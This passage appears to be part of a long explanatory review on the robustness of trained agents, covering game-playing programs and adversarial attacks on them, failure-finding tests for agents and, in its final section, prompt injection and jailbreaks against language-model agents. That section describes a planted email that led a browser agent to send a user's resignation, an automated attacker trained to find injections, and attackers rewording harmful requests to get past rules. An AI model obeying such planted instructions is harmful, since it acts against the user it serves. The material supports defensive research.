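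The evidence comes from nine games, including Connect Four and Go on a 3-by-3 board. For most of them, the researchers built about 1,000 agents, mainly by running search programs at different depths. They calculated the equilibrium mixture over all the agents, set aside the agents in that mixture as the first cluster, and repeated this with the rest. The clusters were largest at intermediate strength and smaller among the strongest agents. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) found the same pattern in human games from online servers, and *JiangJun* (2023) found it in more than 10,000 games of Xiangqi (Chinese chess).

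The cycle formed by KataGo, its adversary and human amateurs doesn't fit this theory well. In its simplest version, a game divides into layers, and every agent in a higher layer beats every agent in a lower one. Agents that form a cycle must then share a layer, which puts KataGo in the same layer as amateurs, who would almost never beat it.

The theory could still hold if KataGo is further from perfect play than its rating suggests and the top narrows somewhere above KataGo's level. In that case, a superhuman rating doesn't show that an agent has left the wide part of the top.

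The samples were also unlikely to contain anything like the cyclic adversary, because human players and search programs try to play well against everyone, while the adversary trained against a single victim. *Spinning Tops* warns that an algorithm told to beat certain opponents may produce a very weak agent that beats only those opponents.

### Training against many opponents

The spinning-top theory also suggests training an agent against a complete cluster as a remedy. If the agent learns to beat every member, it must belong to a better cluster. This requires a population at least as large as the cluster. In the chess data, clusters were never much larger than 50, but nobody can list every style of play in a game like Go.

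Fictitious play, which dates from 1951, builds its population from the agent's own history. Each new policy is a best response to the average of all the earlier ones, and the exploitability of that average converges to zero. Double oracle chooses the mixture of opponents more carefully:

1. Start with a few policies and play them all against each other.
2. Calculate the equilibrium of the resulting table of scores, which gives a mixture of the policies.
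3. Find a best response to that mixture and add it to the set.
4. Repeat until the best response gains nothing.

Starting from "always rock" in rock-paper-scissors, the method adds paper and then scissors. With all three in the table, the equilibrium is to play each equally often, and no further policy improves on it. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) adapts the method to large games by using reinforcement learning to find an approximate best response in step 3.

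Both guarantees depend on finding true best responses. If training in step 3 misses an exploit, PSRO can stop with the weakness still there. Each pass also requires solving a complete reinforcement learning problem, and there may be many passes. In the alternating Go experiment, training each new adversary roughly corresponded to step 3, and the adversaries used most of the compute.

DeepMind trained AlphaStar, its StarCraft II program, in a league of agents with different objectives. Alongside the main agents, the league included exploiters, which were trained to find strategies that beat other agents in the league. An exploiter that was weak in general could still be useful, because the main agents had to learn to beat it. The exploiters are not guaranteed to find every weakness, and the compute required grows with the number of agents.

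Czempin and Gleave tested a much simpler population method against new adversaries. They trained one agent, the protagonist, against *n* opponents that differed only in their random starting weights. The opponents trained against the frozen protagonist, then the protagonist trained against all of them, and so on. Since every agent trained for as long as the protagonist, the method used *n* + 1 times as many training steps as self-play.

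In Laser Tag, a grid game in which two players score by hitting each other with a beam, an adversary needed on average fewer than 15 million training steps to outperform a self-play agent that had trained for 25 million. Some self-play agents were much harder to beat than others. Adversaries needed more steps against agents that had trained with populations of 20 to 80 opponents, and larger populations generally gave more protection.

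The other game was Simple Push, in which one player tries to work out which of two landmarks the other is guarding. In this game, two opponents gave as much protection as larger populations, and the adversaries no longer did better than an ordinary self-play opponent. But the original Simple Push wasn't vulnerable, and the attack worked only after Czempin and Gleave added a channel through which the players could send each other meaningless signals.

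These results support training against varied opponents, but this takes far more compute. With 80 opponents, the agents trained for about 2 billion steps in total, compared with 25 million for the self-play agent. The comparison held the protagonist's own training constant, so we can't tell from it how robust a self-play agent would be with the same total compute.

### Learning from regret

Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR) trains an agent using its regrets, without needing to train best responses. For every action in every situation, the agent keeps a running total of its regret, which is how much more it would have scored by choosing that action. In the usual version, it then plays each action in proportion to its total, ignoring negative totals. Suppose it plays rock against paper in the first round and scores −1. Paper would have tied, a regret of 1, and scissors would have won,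 a regret of 2. In the next round, the agent therefore plays scissors two-thirds of the time and paper one-third.

The guarantee depends on each player's overall regret, which is the extra amount per game that the player would have won with the best single policy in hindsight. When two learners play each other, the average of their overall regrets equals the exploitability of their average policies, so regrets of 0.02 and 0.04 give an exploitability of 0.03. CFR drives both regrets towards zero by reducing the regret in each situation separately.

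The guarantee applies to the average of all the policies used during training, not the latest one, so the agent has to store or reconstruct that average. Exact CFR also has to keep totals for every situation a player can face. Neural versions estimate regrets from sampled games, but Rudolph and colleagues note that the most direct version must reweight those samples, which makes the estimates very noisy in long games.

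CFR-based programs have beaten professional poker players, but Texas hold'em has only 1,326 possible private hands. Stratego, a board game in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces, has more than 10³³ possible arrangements (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025, *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*). Stratego games also often last hundreds of moves, and DeepMind (2022) says this is why poker techniques don't carry over.

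### Self-play with a restraint

Another approach keeps self-play but discourages the policy from swinging too far. Magnetic mirror descent (MMD) picks the next policy π by maximising

expected value of π − α × (distance from π to ρ) − (1/η) × (distance from π to the current policy)

where ρ is a reference policy, for instance one that chooses every action equally often. The distances are KL divergences, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. The first penalty pulls the policy towards the reference, and the second limits the size of each step.

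The pull makes self-play reduce exploitability more for the lopsided rock-paper-scissors player from earlier, which has probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. With α and η both at 1 and an even reference policy, one step of self-play changes these probabilities to about 0.39, 0.37 and 0.24, and exploitability falls from 0.30 to 0.16. Without the pull, the same step gives 0.44, 0.40 and 0.16, and exploitability falls only to 0.28. When the step is repeated, the policy settles on the even mixture if the pull is included, and otherwise circles outwards towards playing a single move.

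In most games the equilibrium isn't an even mixture, so a fixed reference leaves the policy somewhere between the equilibrium and the reference. To avoid this, training can gradually weaken the pull toward the reference or keep moving the reference. DeepNash, DeepMind's Stratego program, moves the reference. According to *Stratego Master*, an account of the system, DeepNash trained for a fixed number of steps with a reward for staying close to the reference policy. The latest policy then became the new reference, and the cycle repeated until the reference stopped changing.

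In theory, the current policy converges to an equilibrium, so there is no average policy to reconstruct. DeepNash approximates that process with neural networks, so the guarantee doesn't strictly apply to the finished program. Sokota and colleagues estimate that training DeepNash took two to three months on 1,024 TPU nodes and would have cost $3 million to $4.5 million at 2025 prices.

### What the measurements show

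Exact exploitability figures used to exist mostly for tiny games like Leduc poker, where an agent can revisit every situation many times. Rudolph and colleagues wrote programs to calculate exploitability in five larger games, each with between 6 million and 27 million information states (situations that a player can tell apart). One was a version of liar's dice, and the others were versions of tic-tac-toe and 3-by-3 Hex in which players can't see each other's moves.

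They compared seven algorithms. For each algorithm in each game, they tried 50 combinations of settings with three random seeds each, then reran the best five with ten new seeds. The total was 7,000 training runs of 10 million steps each.

| Family | Algorithm tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious play | NFSP | Matched the best in a few cases, usually worse |
| Double oracle | PSRO | Mostly poor, with occasional success in one game |
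| Regret minimisation | ESCHER | Poor in every game |
| DeepNash's method | R-NaD | Matched the best in a few cases, usually worse |
| General policy gradient | PPO, PPG, MMD | Lowest exploitability, with little between them |

The game in which PSRO occasionally succeeded was a Hex variant that the first player can always win, even without seeing the opponent's stones. With several groups of settings, PSRO found an exact equilibrium for some seeds but not others.

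The result is surprising because researchers had mostly treated PPO as a weak baseline for such games. However, Rudolph and colleagues gave all three general methods a much larger bonus for random behaviour than is usual in single-player problems, based on earlier work with MMD. The bonus acts much like the pull towards an even reference policy, so the experiment supports self-play only with a strong restraint of this kind.

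The comparison also used a fixed and fairly small training budget. Preliminary runs suggested that every algorithm would have kept improving after 10 million steps, and methods that train a new best response on each pass may need longer to perform well. The experiment included only the original version of PSRO, which has dozens of variants. Rudolph and colleagues had predicted that the general methods would win, and they published every run so that others could check whether they had tuned the competing methods fairly.

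Policy-gradient methods have improved since then. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (May 2026) reported that its method, VRPO, had at least 15% lower exploitability than PPO, MMD and others in similar games, while using about 5% more computation.

Full-size no-limit poker is too large for researchers to measure a program's exploitability exactly, so they use local best response, a limited search for profitable replies that gives a lower bound. In 2017 Viliam Lisý and Michael Bowling used it on several leading poker programs, which lost more to it than they would have lost by folding every hand. Those programs had approximately solved simplified versions of poker, and the guarantees of CFR applied only to those versions.

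### AlphaZero where perfect play is known

In *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, Kong, Ram and Yu (2026) tested whether self-play with tree search reaches perfect play in Connect Four and Chomp. Both games are smaller than Go and, like Go, have no hidden information, and a solver can check every move. In Chomp, players take turns choosing a square on a grid and removing it along with everything below and to the right. Whoever has to take the top-left square loses.

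One study compared standard AlphaZero training with a version that also learned from the solver's choices. Each agent played 60 games against itself per setting, spread over three training runs.

| Game | Standard: perfect games | Standard: correct moves | With solver: perfect games | With solver: correct moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | 0 of 60 | 78.5% | 0 of 60 | 84.9% |
| Chomp, 9 by 10 | 0 of 60 | 60.9% | 34 of 60 | 94.8% |
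| Chomp, 10 by 11 | 0 of 60 | 47.4% | 60 of 60 | 100% |

On both Chomp boards, the standard agent's first move was wrong in all 60 games. The first player can always win at Chomp, so a perfect opponent would beat this agent every time, whether the agent moved first or second. In Connect Four, some of the moves counted as wrong may only have been slower wins, because the solver scores faster wins higher. But the agent also repeatedly gave up winning positions in a game that Kong and colleagues examined move by move.

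The standard agent made no mistakes in sample games on square Chomp boards. A simple way to win on a square board is to leave only the top row and left column, then mirror the opponent's moves between them. No such shortcut is known for rectangular boards in general. Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, had already found that AlphaZero-style learning struggles with Nim, another game where the winning rule is mathematical and hard to learn from nearby positions.

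Learning from the solver helped a great deal, which suggests that self-play had been giving the agent too weak a signal. This method isn't available for Go, which nobody has a solver for. Even the agent that played 60 perfect games chose a wrong move in 6 of 35 randomly generated positions on the same board. Some of those positions might never arise against an agent that plays the winning line, but the errors show that an agent's own games can reveal little about how it plays in other positions.

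### What people found by playing the agents

When an agent's exploitability can't be calculated, people can look for weaknesses by playing against it. If they find none, that is stronger evidence that the agent is hard to exploit when they knew what they were facing and could try again.

OpenAI let the public play against OpenAI Five, a team of agents for the video game Dota 2, for a few days in April 2019. The agents won more than 99% of over 7,000 games, but *Spinning Tops* lists OpenAI Five among the large projects in which human players found exploits. AlphaStar reached the top league of human StarCraft players, but it played anonymously on the public ladder, so its opponents had little chance to study it and come back with a plan.

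DeepNash's best-known result has the same limitation. In 2022 it won 42 of 50 games on the Stratego site Gravon and ranked third. Sokota and colleagues object that most strong players had left the site by then. The opponents also didn't know that they were playing a program with a fixed strategy, so they had no reason to look for a weakness and reuse it. At the 2023 world championship, where people could challenge DeepNash openly, it won 19 games and lost 9, losing to most of the highest-ranked players who challenged it.

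Plain self-play has held up better in a recent test. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained an agent for an online strategy game with hidden information, using four GPUs for a week. The agent came first in all ten weekly rankings during two months on the public ladder, and beat the two strongest humans 189–67 and 32–18. Losing a quarter of the games to a top player doesn't necessarily mean the player found an exploit; a human win rate that rose steadily over the series would be better evidence of one.

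### Ataraxos: strength without a measure of exploitability

Ataraxos, the Stratego program built by Sokota and colleagues, has passed the most demanding human test of this kind. In 2025 it beat Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, with 15 wins, 1 loss and 4 draws. Niemeijer knew the program wouldn't adapt to him. The games took place over three weeks to give him time to prepare, and he earned $100 for each win. At the world championship that August, Ataraxos won 38 of 40 games against attendees.

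Ataraxos, which cost less than $8,000 to train, uses self-play with a restraint, as DeepNash does. Its restraint is strong early in training and weaker later. Relaxing it too quickly made the policy much less random and often easy to exploit, so the restraint seems to matter for robustness as well as strength.

The match is good evidence that Ataraxos is stronger than any human at ordinary Stratego, and some evidence that it has no weakness a champion can find in 20 games. Twenty games is a small search compared with the one that found the cyclic attack on KataGo.

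Ataraxos guesses the opponent's hidden pieces with a network trained on its own self-play games, then simulates continuations in which both sides play as it would. An adversary might therefore start by arranging or moving its pieces very differently, which could make both the guesses and the simulations inaccurate. Sokota and colleagues anticipated part of this problem and trained the guessing network in a way meant to help with unfamiliar opponents. They also found that the search needs a penalty for straying from the trained policy. Without it, the program's rating fell from 2,218 to 1,733, below its rating of 2,095 with no search, because the search exploited quirks of its own network that other opponents didn't share.

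Nobody appears to have published an attack in which an adversary trains against a frozen copy of Ataraxos. Ataraxos takes about 1.26 seconds per move with search on an H100 processor, roughly 300 times as long as without it, so an adversary would probably have to start training against the version without search, as the Go adversary did. Luck and bluffing make one-sided results rarer in Stratego than in Go, so even a serious exploit might not produce a 97% win rate. But Ataraxos would still be exploitable if an adversary played both colours equally often and reliably won more games than it lost. If that adversary also lost to ordinary club players, Ataraxos would have the same kind of weakness as KataGo.

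## Can failures of earlier agents help find those of later ones?

Testers can find a later agent's rare failures with hundreds or thousands of times less testing if they use earlier agents' failures to learn which situations are dangerous. Rerunning the old failures is less reliable, because training often fixes those exact cases without fixing similar ones.

### The cost of seeing one failure

If an agent fails with probability p in each episode, the chance of seeing no failure in N independent episodes is (1 − p)ᴺ. For an agent that fails on average once in 100,000 episodes, this chance is 37% after 100,000 episodes and 5% after 300,000. A tester therefore needs about 3/p random episodes, or 300,000 for this agent, for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. By the same rule, an agent that completes 1,000 episodes without failing could still have a failure rate of 0.3%.

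Measuring the failure rate takes far more episodes. If the agent fails in a fraction p of episodes, an estimate from N random episodes is typically off by about 1/√(Np) of the true rate. An error of 10% therefore requires around 100 failures, or ten million episodes for this agent.

In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind imagine a car company for which one crash outweighs the benefits of 100 million crash-free miles. By the 3/p rule, the company would have to drive about 300 million miles without a crash to be 95% confident that its car was worth deploying.

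### Testing dangerous situations more often

Importance sampling reduces the number of test episodes needed by testing likely failures more often, then weighting the results to correct for the oversampling. Suppose that 1% of starting situations are hard, and that the agent fails in one of every 1,000 episodes that start in them and never fails in the others. A tester who starts half the episodes in hard situations will see a failure about once in 2,000 episodes instead of once in 100,000, and has a 95% chance of seeing one within 6,000.

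Hard starts are now 50 times as common as in normal use, so the tester counts each failure as 1/50 of a failure. Ten failures in 20,000 episodes give (10 × 1/50)/20,000, which is the correct rate of one in 100,000.

Using only hard starts would be twice as fast, but would miss any failures in easy ones. If half the tests use easy starts, a failure in one counts as 0.99/0.5 = 1.98, or 99 times as much as a failure in a hard start. A tester who has misjudged which starts are hard will therefore usually get an estimate that is too low, and occasionally one that is far too high.

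Uesato and colleagues trained a network f(x) to predict the probability of failure from each start x. They proved that with an exact predictor, the estimated failure rate varies least if the tester chooses starts in proportion to their normal frequency times √f(x). If one of two equally common starts is 100 times as likely to lead to failure, it gets ten times as many tests. To choose starts this way, the tester draws one at random, keeps it with probability √f(x), and otherwise draws again. Drawing takes almost no compute, because the agent runs only on the starts that the tester keeps. A poor predictor makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it, as long as f(x) never gets too close to zero.

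### Learning from weaker versions of the same agent

The predictor has to learn from failures, but a good agent rarely fails. Uesato and colleagues therefore used failures of weaker versions of the agent, from episodes that the developers had already recorded during training.

The researchers tested two kinds of agent. One drove a car around randomly generated tracks in the racing simulator TORCS, and failed if it hit a wall. The other had to keep a simulated humanoid standing from various poses, and failed if its head dropped below a fixed height. The predictor received the track or pose, how far training had progressed, and the amount of noise if the agent explored by adding noise to its actions. The researchers left out the beginning of training, when the agents failed very often.

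To search for a failure, they drew 1,000 tracks or 10,000 poses, ran the final agent on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent failed. They compared this with random testing and with rerunning every start that had caused a failure in training. The table gives the median number of episodes needed to find a failure, over five agents of each kind.

| Method | Driving | Humanoid |
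|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Rerunning failures from training | No old failure recurred | 10,000 |
| Predictor | 5 | 33 |
| Median speed-up of predictor over random testing | 198 times | 3,100 times |

The saving in time was smaller, because the predictor also had to be trained. For the humanoid, the search still took only 76 minutes including that training, compared with 77 hours for random testing. Random testing would have needed about 330,000 episodes for a 95% chance of finding a failure, which is more episodes than the agent's whole training used.

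The predictor helped less with estimating the failure rate than with finding one failure, because an estimate has to account for every common kind of failure. To get within a factor of three of the true rate with 95% confidence, the predictor-guided method needed 750 driving episodes instead of 11,000, and 15,000 humanoid episodes instead of about 510,000. These results also suggest that the predictor had not focused on just one kind of failure. If it had, the correction would have made the estimates erratic.

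Uesato and colleagues also used the method to choose among 50 versions of the humanoid agent saved during training. Under random testing, 36 never failed, so the tester could only pick one of those at random. The predictor helped find a version more than three times as reliable. Reliability rose and fell during training, so the last version would not have been a safe choice.

### When the final agent fails in a new way

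The method assumes that weaker versions fail in ways related to the final agent's failures. Uesato and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified formula:

probability of failure = g(start) × h(agent)

Here g measures how dangerous the start is, and h measures how prone the agent is to failure. If a weak version fails 100 times as often as the final one, the predictor can learn g from it 100 times as fast. An error in h does no harm, because the search only uses the ranking of starts by danger.

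The assumption fails if the final agent's failures are very different from the earlier ones. Suppose early versions of the humanoid fell whenever they leaned forward, while the final version can handle leaning but falls from a rare pose with its legs crossed. The predictor would keep selecting leaning poses and might take longer than random testing to find a failure. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge this limit, though it didn't arise in their two tasks. They suggest running random tests alongside the guided ones, which at worst requires twice as much testing as random testing alone.

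The method can also miss an old weakness, such as the one behind the gift attack on KataGo, if that weakness never caused a failure in the training record.

### Mazes that defeat several agents

A tester can also search for dangerous situations directly. In *Uncovering Surprising Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning via Worst-Case Analysis*, Ruderman, Everett and colleagues studied agents that navigate 3D mazes from a first-person view and match human performance on average. They searched for maze layouts that minimized an agent's expected reward. The search used only the agent's scores, so it didn't need access to the agent's network.

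*Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* (Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019) describes mazes in which agents completely failed to reach the goal. Random sampling almost never produces such mazes. The agents kept failing after the researchers removed many of the walls, so the complexity of the mazes wasn't the cause.

Ruderman and colleagues then tried the mazes on other agents, and the failures transferred, even to agents with significantly different architectures. A fault in one network design is therefore unlikely to be the cause. If the agents all learned from similar mazes, the cause could be a gap in their training mazes. Training agents on different sets of mazes would test this.

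A maze that defeated an old agent is therefore worth trying on a new agent, even one with a different design. Mazes may transfer more easily than the original Go adversary did, because a maze puts any agent directly into the dangerous situation.

### Positions that an older version plays better

Earlier agents can also show that a failure was avoidable. In *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity*, Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues (2024) looked for positions in which TiZero, a football agent, did worse than a reference agent. TiZero had trained for 45 days and was the strongest agent for full 11-a-side games in Google's football simulator. The reference agents were three simple bots and 48 versions of TiZero saved during its training.

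Their method, MADRID, keeps a grid of 160 cells for each reference agent, one for each part of the pitch where the ball might start. It fills the grids as follows:

1. Take a stored position and move the players and ball slightly at random.
2. Let the reference agent play TiZero from there, and let TiZero play itself.
3. Score each game 1 for a goal, −1 for conceding and 0 for neither, and subtract TiZero's score from the reference agent's.
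4. Store the new position if its cell is empty or holds a position with a smaller gap.

Keeping the worst position in each cell makes the collection varied, whereas an adversary trained by reinforcement learning tends to settle on one exploit. TiZero was stronger than every reference agent when play started from random positions, but from the positions MADRID collected, the reference agent scored against it about 70% of the time within 128 steps, a small fraction of a full game.

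TiZero passed to teammates who were clearly offside, shot into its own goal, and tried to score from narrow angles. Its players always sprinted and tried to block opponents rather than tackle them, so an opponent could walk past three defenders and score. It also failed to pass to better-placed teammates, although even the easiest bot made such passes.

The later versions of TiZero exposed larger gaps than the early ones, so a reference agent is more useful to a tester when it is nearly as good as the agent under test. Some of the gaps are probably due to luck, because the simulator is random and MADRID computes many averages, each over only four repetitions, and keeps the largest. The positions are also artificial, and TiZero might never reach some of them in a normal match.

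### Choosing tests that work on many agents

Samvelyan and colleagues tested only TiZero, so their results don't show whether other football agents make the same mistakes. *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* (Betten, Mazouni and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem by using several agents to select tests. A test's difficulty is the share of agents that fail it, so a test that four of five agents fail scores 0.8, but a test that they all fail scores 0 because it may be impossible. The method groups tests by how the agents behave in them and keeps the most difficult in each group.

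Across four environments, tests selected this way exposed more weaknesses than tests selected with a single agent. But the rule for impossible tests could discard the most widely shared failures. If every Go program in the set misjudged a ring of stones, the position would score zero, even though an amateur could save the ring. Adding a human's solution to the results would prevent this.

### A fall in simulation and on a real robot

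A simulated agent and a real robot running the same policy are also related agents, and testers would much rather discover falls in simulation than on the real robot. In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) attacked two controllers for ANYmal, a four-legged robot. One was simple and walked without seeing the terrain, and the other had helped a team win a DARPA competition for robots in underground environments.

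The simple controller survived 1,000 trials of standard push tests in simulation. A learned adversary, limited to pushes no harder than those in the tests, made the robot fall every time. Only three of 100 volunteers with a background in robotics could topple the simulated robot when each had five minutes to try with a joystick.

The adversary attacking the competition controller could send misleading movement commands and add errors to the robot's estimate of its own tilt. The researchers penalised abrupt changes so that the errors would resemble those of real sensors. The robot lost its balance in both simulation and reality when tilt errors could reach 3 degrees, but stayed up in both when the limit was 2 degrees. Errors in the real robot's estimate had reached almost 3 degrees on flat indoor ground, so the attack was close to conditions the robot might meet without an adversary.

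The simulation therefore predicted the failure and roughly where it began. Shi and colleagues couldn't reproduce the simulated pushes accurately on the real robot, so the comparison covers only commands and tilt errors.

They then retrained the competition controller, with the learned adversary present in 5% of cases. New adversaries failed to topple it, even with tilt errors of up to 5 degrees, and it walked about as accurately as before. The simple controller did less well in a test that started with pushes from one side only. After it was retrained, a new adversary that could push from both sides toppled it again, mainly from the other side.

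### When old failures only confirm a repair

Rerunning the first set of pushes on the simple controller would have shown only that it had learned to withstand those pushes. Retesting KataGo against the attacks it had trained on had the same limit. In the driving experiment of Uesato and colleagues, the agent did not crash again on any of the usable tracks from training, but it still crashed about once in every 1,000 episodes of random testing. Old failures are worth rerunning to check that a repair has lasted, but passing these tests is weak evidence of safety if the agent has trained on them.

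Failure records also go out of date. *DreamTest* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reran the final version of a simulated parking agent on 4,547 settings from its training record. The agent now passed 71 settings that it had once failed, and failed 20 that it had once passed. The original failure rate was 2.6%, so about 60% of the old failures had disappeared, and about 30% of the current failures were in settings recorded as safe. Exploration during training may explain some of these changes.

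Earlier evaluations of failure predictors had treated such records as correct. Some also started their searches from known failures, so a search could score well by finding the same failures again. Xu and colleagues therefore checked the results with the final agent and counted only new failures.

Their own predictor uses the observations and actions in the training record, as well as the outcomes, to learn how whole episodes unfold. It then generates several possible episodes from a new setting and estimates how likely they are to end in failure. With the same number of simulator runs, the best searches using this predictor found 29% more new failures than the best alternative in parking, 22% more with a humanoid and 79% more in a driving task. Old episodes therefore helped find new failures even though many of the recorded outcomes were no longer correct.

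In both studies, the predictor learned from the tested agent's own training run. *ReAP* (2026) provides some evidence about transfer between separately trained agents. Its monitor learns from one robot policy's episodes to predict failures while a robot is working. On a different policy for the same set of tasks, the monitor did somewhat worse than on the original, though the results were close. On unfamiliar tasks, it did modestly better than the best alternatives.

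Transfer to new tasks was also weak in *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (2026), which tested agents that save lessons from their failures instead of retraining. Even when the researchers kept only lessons they had checked by hand, agents in four of five set-ups did no better on new tasks than agents without lessons. The lessons helped modestly on the original tasks in all five set-ups, but were tied to those tasks' particular steps and conditions.

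For a new task, a tester may do better to start from the task itself. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) describes a method that concentrates tests where the task is likely to cause failures, by default near the limits of the allowed settings, and otherwise spreads them evenly. On three test problems, it was consistently among the fastest of five methods at finding a first failure.

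## Do the findings hold for language-model agents trained by reinforcement learning?

As with the Go programs, retraining language-model agents stops known attacks, but an attacker who keeps trying often finds another. Longer thinking helps when the agent has a clear rule to follow. Training an attacker and a defender together works better than training on a fixed list of attacks. Researchers can rarely tell whether reinforcement learning caused a given weakness, because these agents first learned from an enormous amount of text.

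### From predicting text to taking actions

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in a huge collection of mostly human writing. In the reinforcement learning that follows, the observation is all the text so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the model itself. The reward usually arrives only when the answer is complete. It may come from a second model trained to predict which answers people prefer or, in mathematics and programming, from a rule that checks the result.

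One common method samples several answers to the same question and compares them. If two of eight answers pass the check, the average reward is 0.25. Training makes the tokens in the passing answers more likely, with a weight of 0.75 (1 − 0.25), and those in the failing answers less likely, with a weight of 0.25. Many models learn this way to write out long reasoning before they answer. Developers often add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, similar to the restraint in DeepNash.

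Tool use works the same way. Some of the tokens form a command, such as opening a web page, and the result becomes part of the model's next input.

### What takes the opponent's place

In a prompt injection attack, someone plants instructions in a web page, email or file to redirect an agent that reads it while working for someone else. This works because the model receives its user's instructions and the text it reads as one stream of tokens, with no firm barrier between them. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a demonstration in which a user asked a browser agent to write an out-of-office reply. The agent read a planted email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead.

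Prompt injection has more in common with an adversarial policy than with an altered Atari screen, because the attacker sends a real email and the agent reads it unaltered. The adversary can also be the user, who seeks help that the developer forbids (a jailbreak), or another agent whose messages or work the victim reads.

An attacker has more freedom against a language-model agent than against a Go program or a robot. A Go adversary has at most 361 points to choose from on each move, and attacks on robots' observations had to keep their changes within a small limit, ε. An email can contain any text, and limiting an attacker to small changes would mean little because one word can reverse an instruction. OpenAI describes the places where an agent may encounter hostile instructions as "an effectively unbounded surface area".

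A language model also has no single score like the result of a Go game. A model that refuses every request never gives harmful help, but it is useless, so developers must weigh safety against helpfulness. People also disagree about which answers are harmful. Exploitability therefore has no exact counterpart for language models, so researchers instead report how often particular attacks succeed.

Developers also release new models every few months and update their safeguards in between, so an attacker can't count on the victim model staying the same. A published attack success rate may describe a model that few people still use.

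### Retraining against an automated attacker

OpenAI trained a language model by reinforcement learning to find prompt injections that work on OpenAI's browser agent. This attacker proposes an injection, and a simulator runs the agent on it and returns the agent's full reasoning and actions. The attacker can revise the injection several times before submitting it. OpenAI then trains the browser agent on the attacks that succeed and repeats the search.

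The loop resembles the alternating rounds of attack and defence in Go, but this attacker gets more information about its victim because it can read the agent's reasoning, which OpenAI hides from outsiders. The attacker found strategies that OpenAI's human testers had missed, including some that led the agent through harmful tasks lasting tens or hundreds of steps. OpenAI released a retrained agent to all users in December 2025 but published no success rates from before or after the retraining, so the size of the improvement is unknown. It considers prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

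Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, publishes attack success rates in its system cards, the reports that accompany new models. VentureBeat took figures from the February 2026 card for an agent that operates a graphical interface with extended thinking switched on. Without extra safeguards, the attack success rate was 17.8% for a single attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. With safeguards, it was 57.1% by the 200th.

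If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, eight attempts would have reached 78.6%. The actual success rate rose more slowly, which suggests that some situations are much harder to attack than others, or that the attacker kept repeating itself. A test that allowed only one attempt would have greatly understated the risk from a persistent attacker.

Later models have done better on some tests. Anthropic reports in its June 2026 card that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a prompt-injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. For coding tasks, Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy's summary of the June card, gives a success rate of 0.41% for adaptive attacks on Fable 5, compared with 2.09% for the earlier Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts per scenario. The risk depends heavily on what the 0.41% measures. If it were the chance per attempt, 200 independent attempts would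 succeed at least once 56% of the time, whereas if it were the share of scenarios in which any of the 200 attempts succeeded, the attacks would have failed in more than 99% of scenarios.

Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* gives a less favourable reading of the June results. It concludes that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking prompt injection, and that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 shows comparable regressions. This is compatible with the benchmark record, because Anthropic also placed Mythos 5 between two earlier models on safety tests for coding and computer use. As with the simulated robots, which model looks more robust depends on the task and the attack.

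These results support the lesson from Go that a defence needs testing against attackers who adapt to it. They show less than the Go experiments about how hard the next attack will be to find, because neither developer reports how much compute a new attacker needs after each round of retraining.

### Does more thinking time help?

In Go, deeper search made KataGo harder to beat but didn't remove its weakness. The nearest equivalent in a language model is a longer chain of reasoning. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) varied how long two OpenAI models, o1-preview and o1-mini, reasoned under attack. The researchers did not train the models against these attacks or describe the attacks to them.

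In some tests, the model was given arithmetic and other mathematics problems, along with a passage that the adversary controlled and the model had been told to ignore. The adversary tried to make the model give a particular wrong answer, such as the correct answer plus 1. For any fixed strength of attack, the attack's success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. In a few cases the rate rose first, apparently because a model with very little thinking time couldn't work out what the attacker wanted.

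The same pattern appeared when the model answered a question from a web page that contained injected instructions. With enough thinking, the attack's success rate fell to zero in most settings. Thinking also helped against an attacker model that learned from its failures over up to 25 attempts. The strongest attack used the victim's weights to optimise inputs that an ordinary user couldn't enter. Longer thinking reduced its success on nearly all tasks, but when given enough freedom, the attack still worked well at every thinking level tested.

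Extra thinking gave little protection against requests for harmful information. The attacker model usually succeeded within a few attempts by removing the obvious bad intent from a request. The developer's rules might then permit an answer. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity in the rules, and compare the model to a judge, who can apply a clear law more accurately with more time but can't use that time to settle what an unclear law should say.

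Forty human testers also attacked o1-preview without knowing how much thinking it was using. They found 20 successful prompts at each of five levels of thinking, and the researchers then tried each prompt at the other four.

| Thinking level | Attacks from other levels that worked | Average attempts per successful attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (least) | 36% | 11.0 |
| 2 | 30% | 16.8 |
| 3 | 21% | 15.6 |
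| 4 | 20% | 15.9 |
| 5 (most) | 19% | 22.6 |

The success rates of attacks from other levels probably overstate the benefit of thinking, because part of the difference between levels may come from the prompts. The prompts tried at level 1 had all beaten a model that was thinking for longer, while those tried at level 5 had all beaten one that was thinking less.

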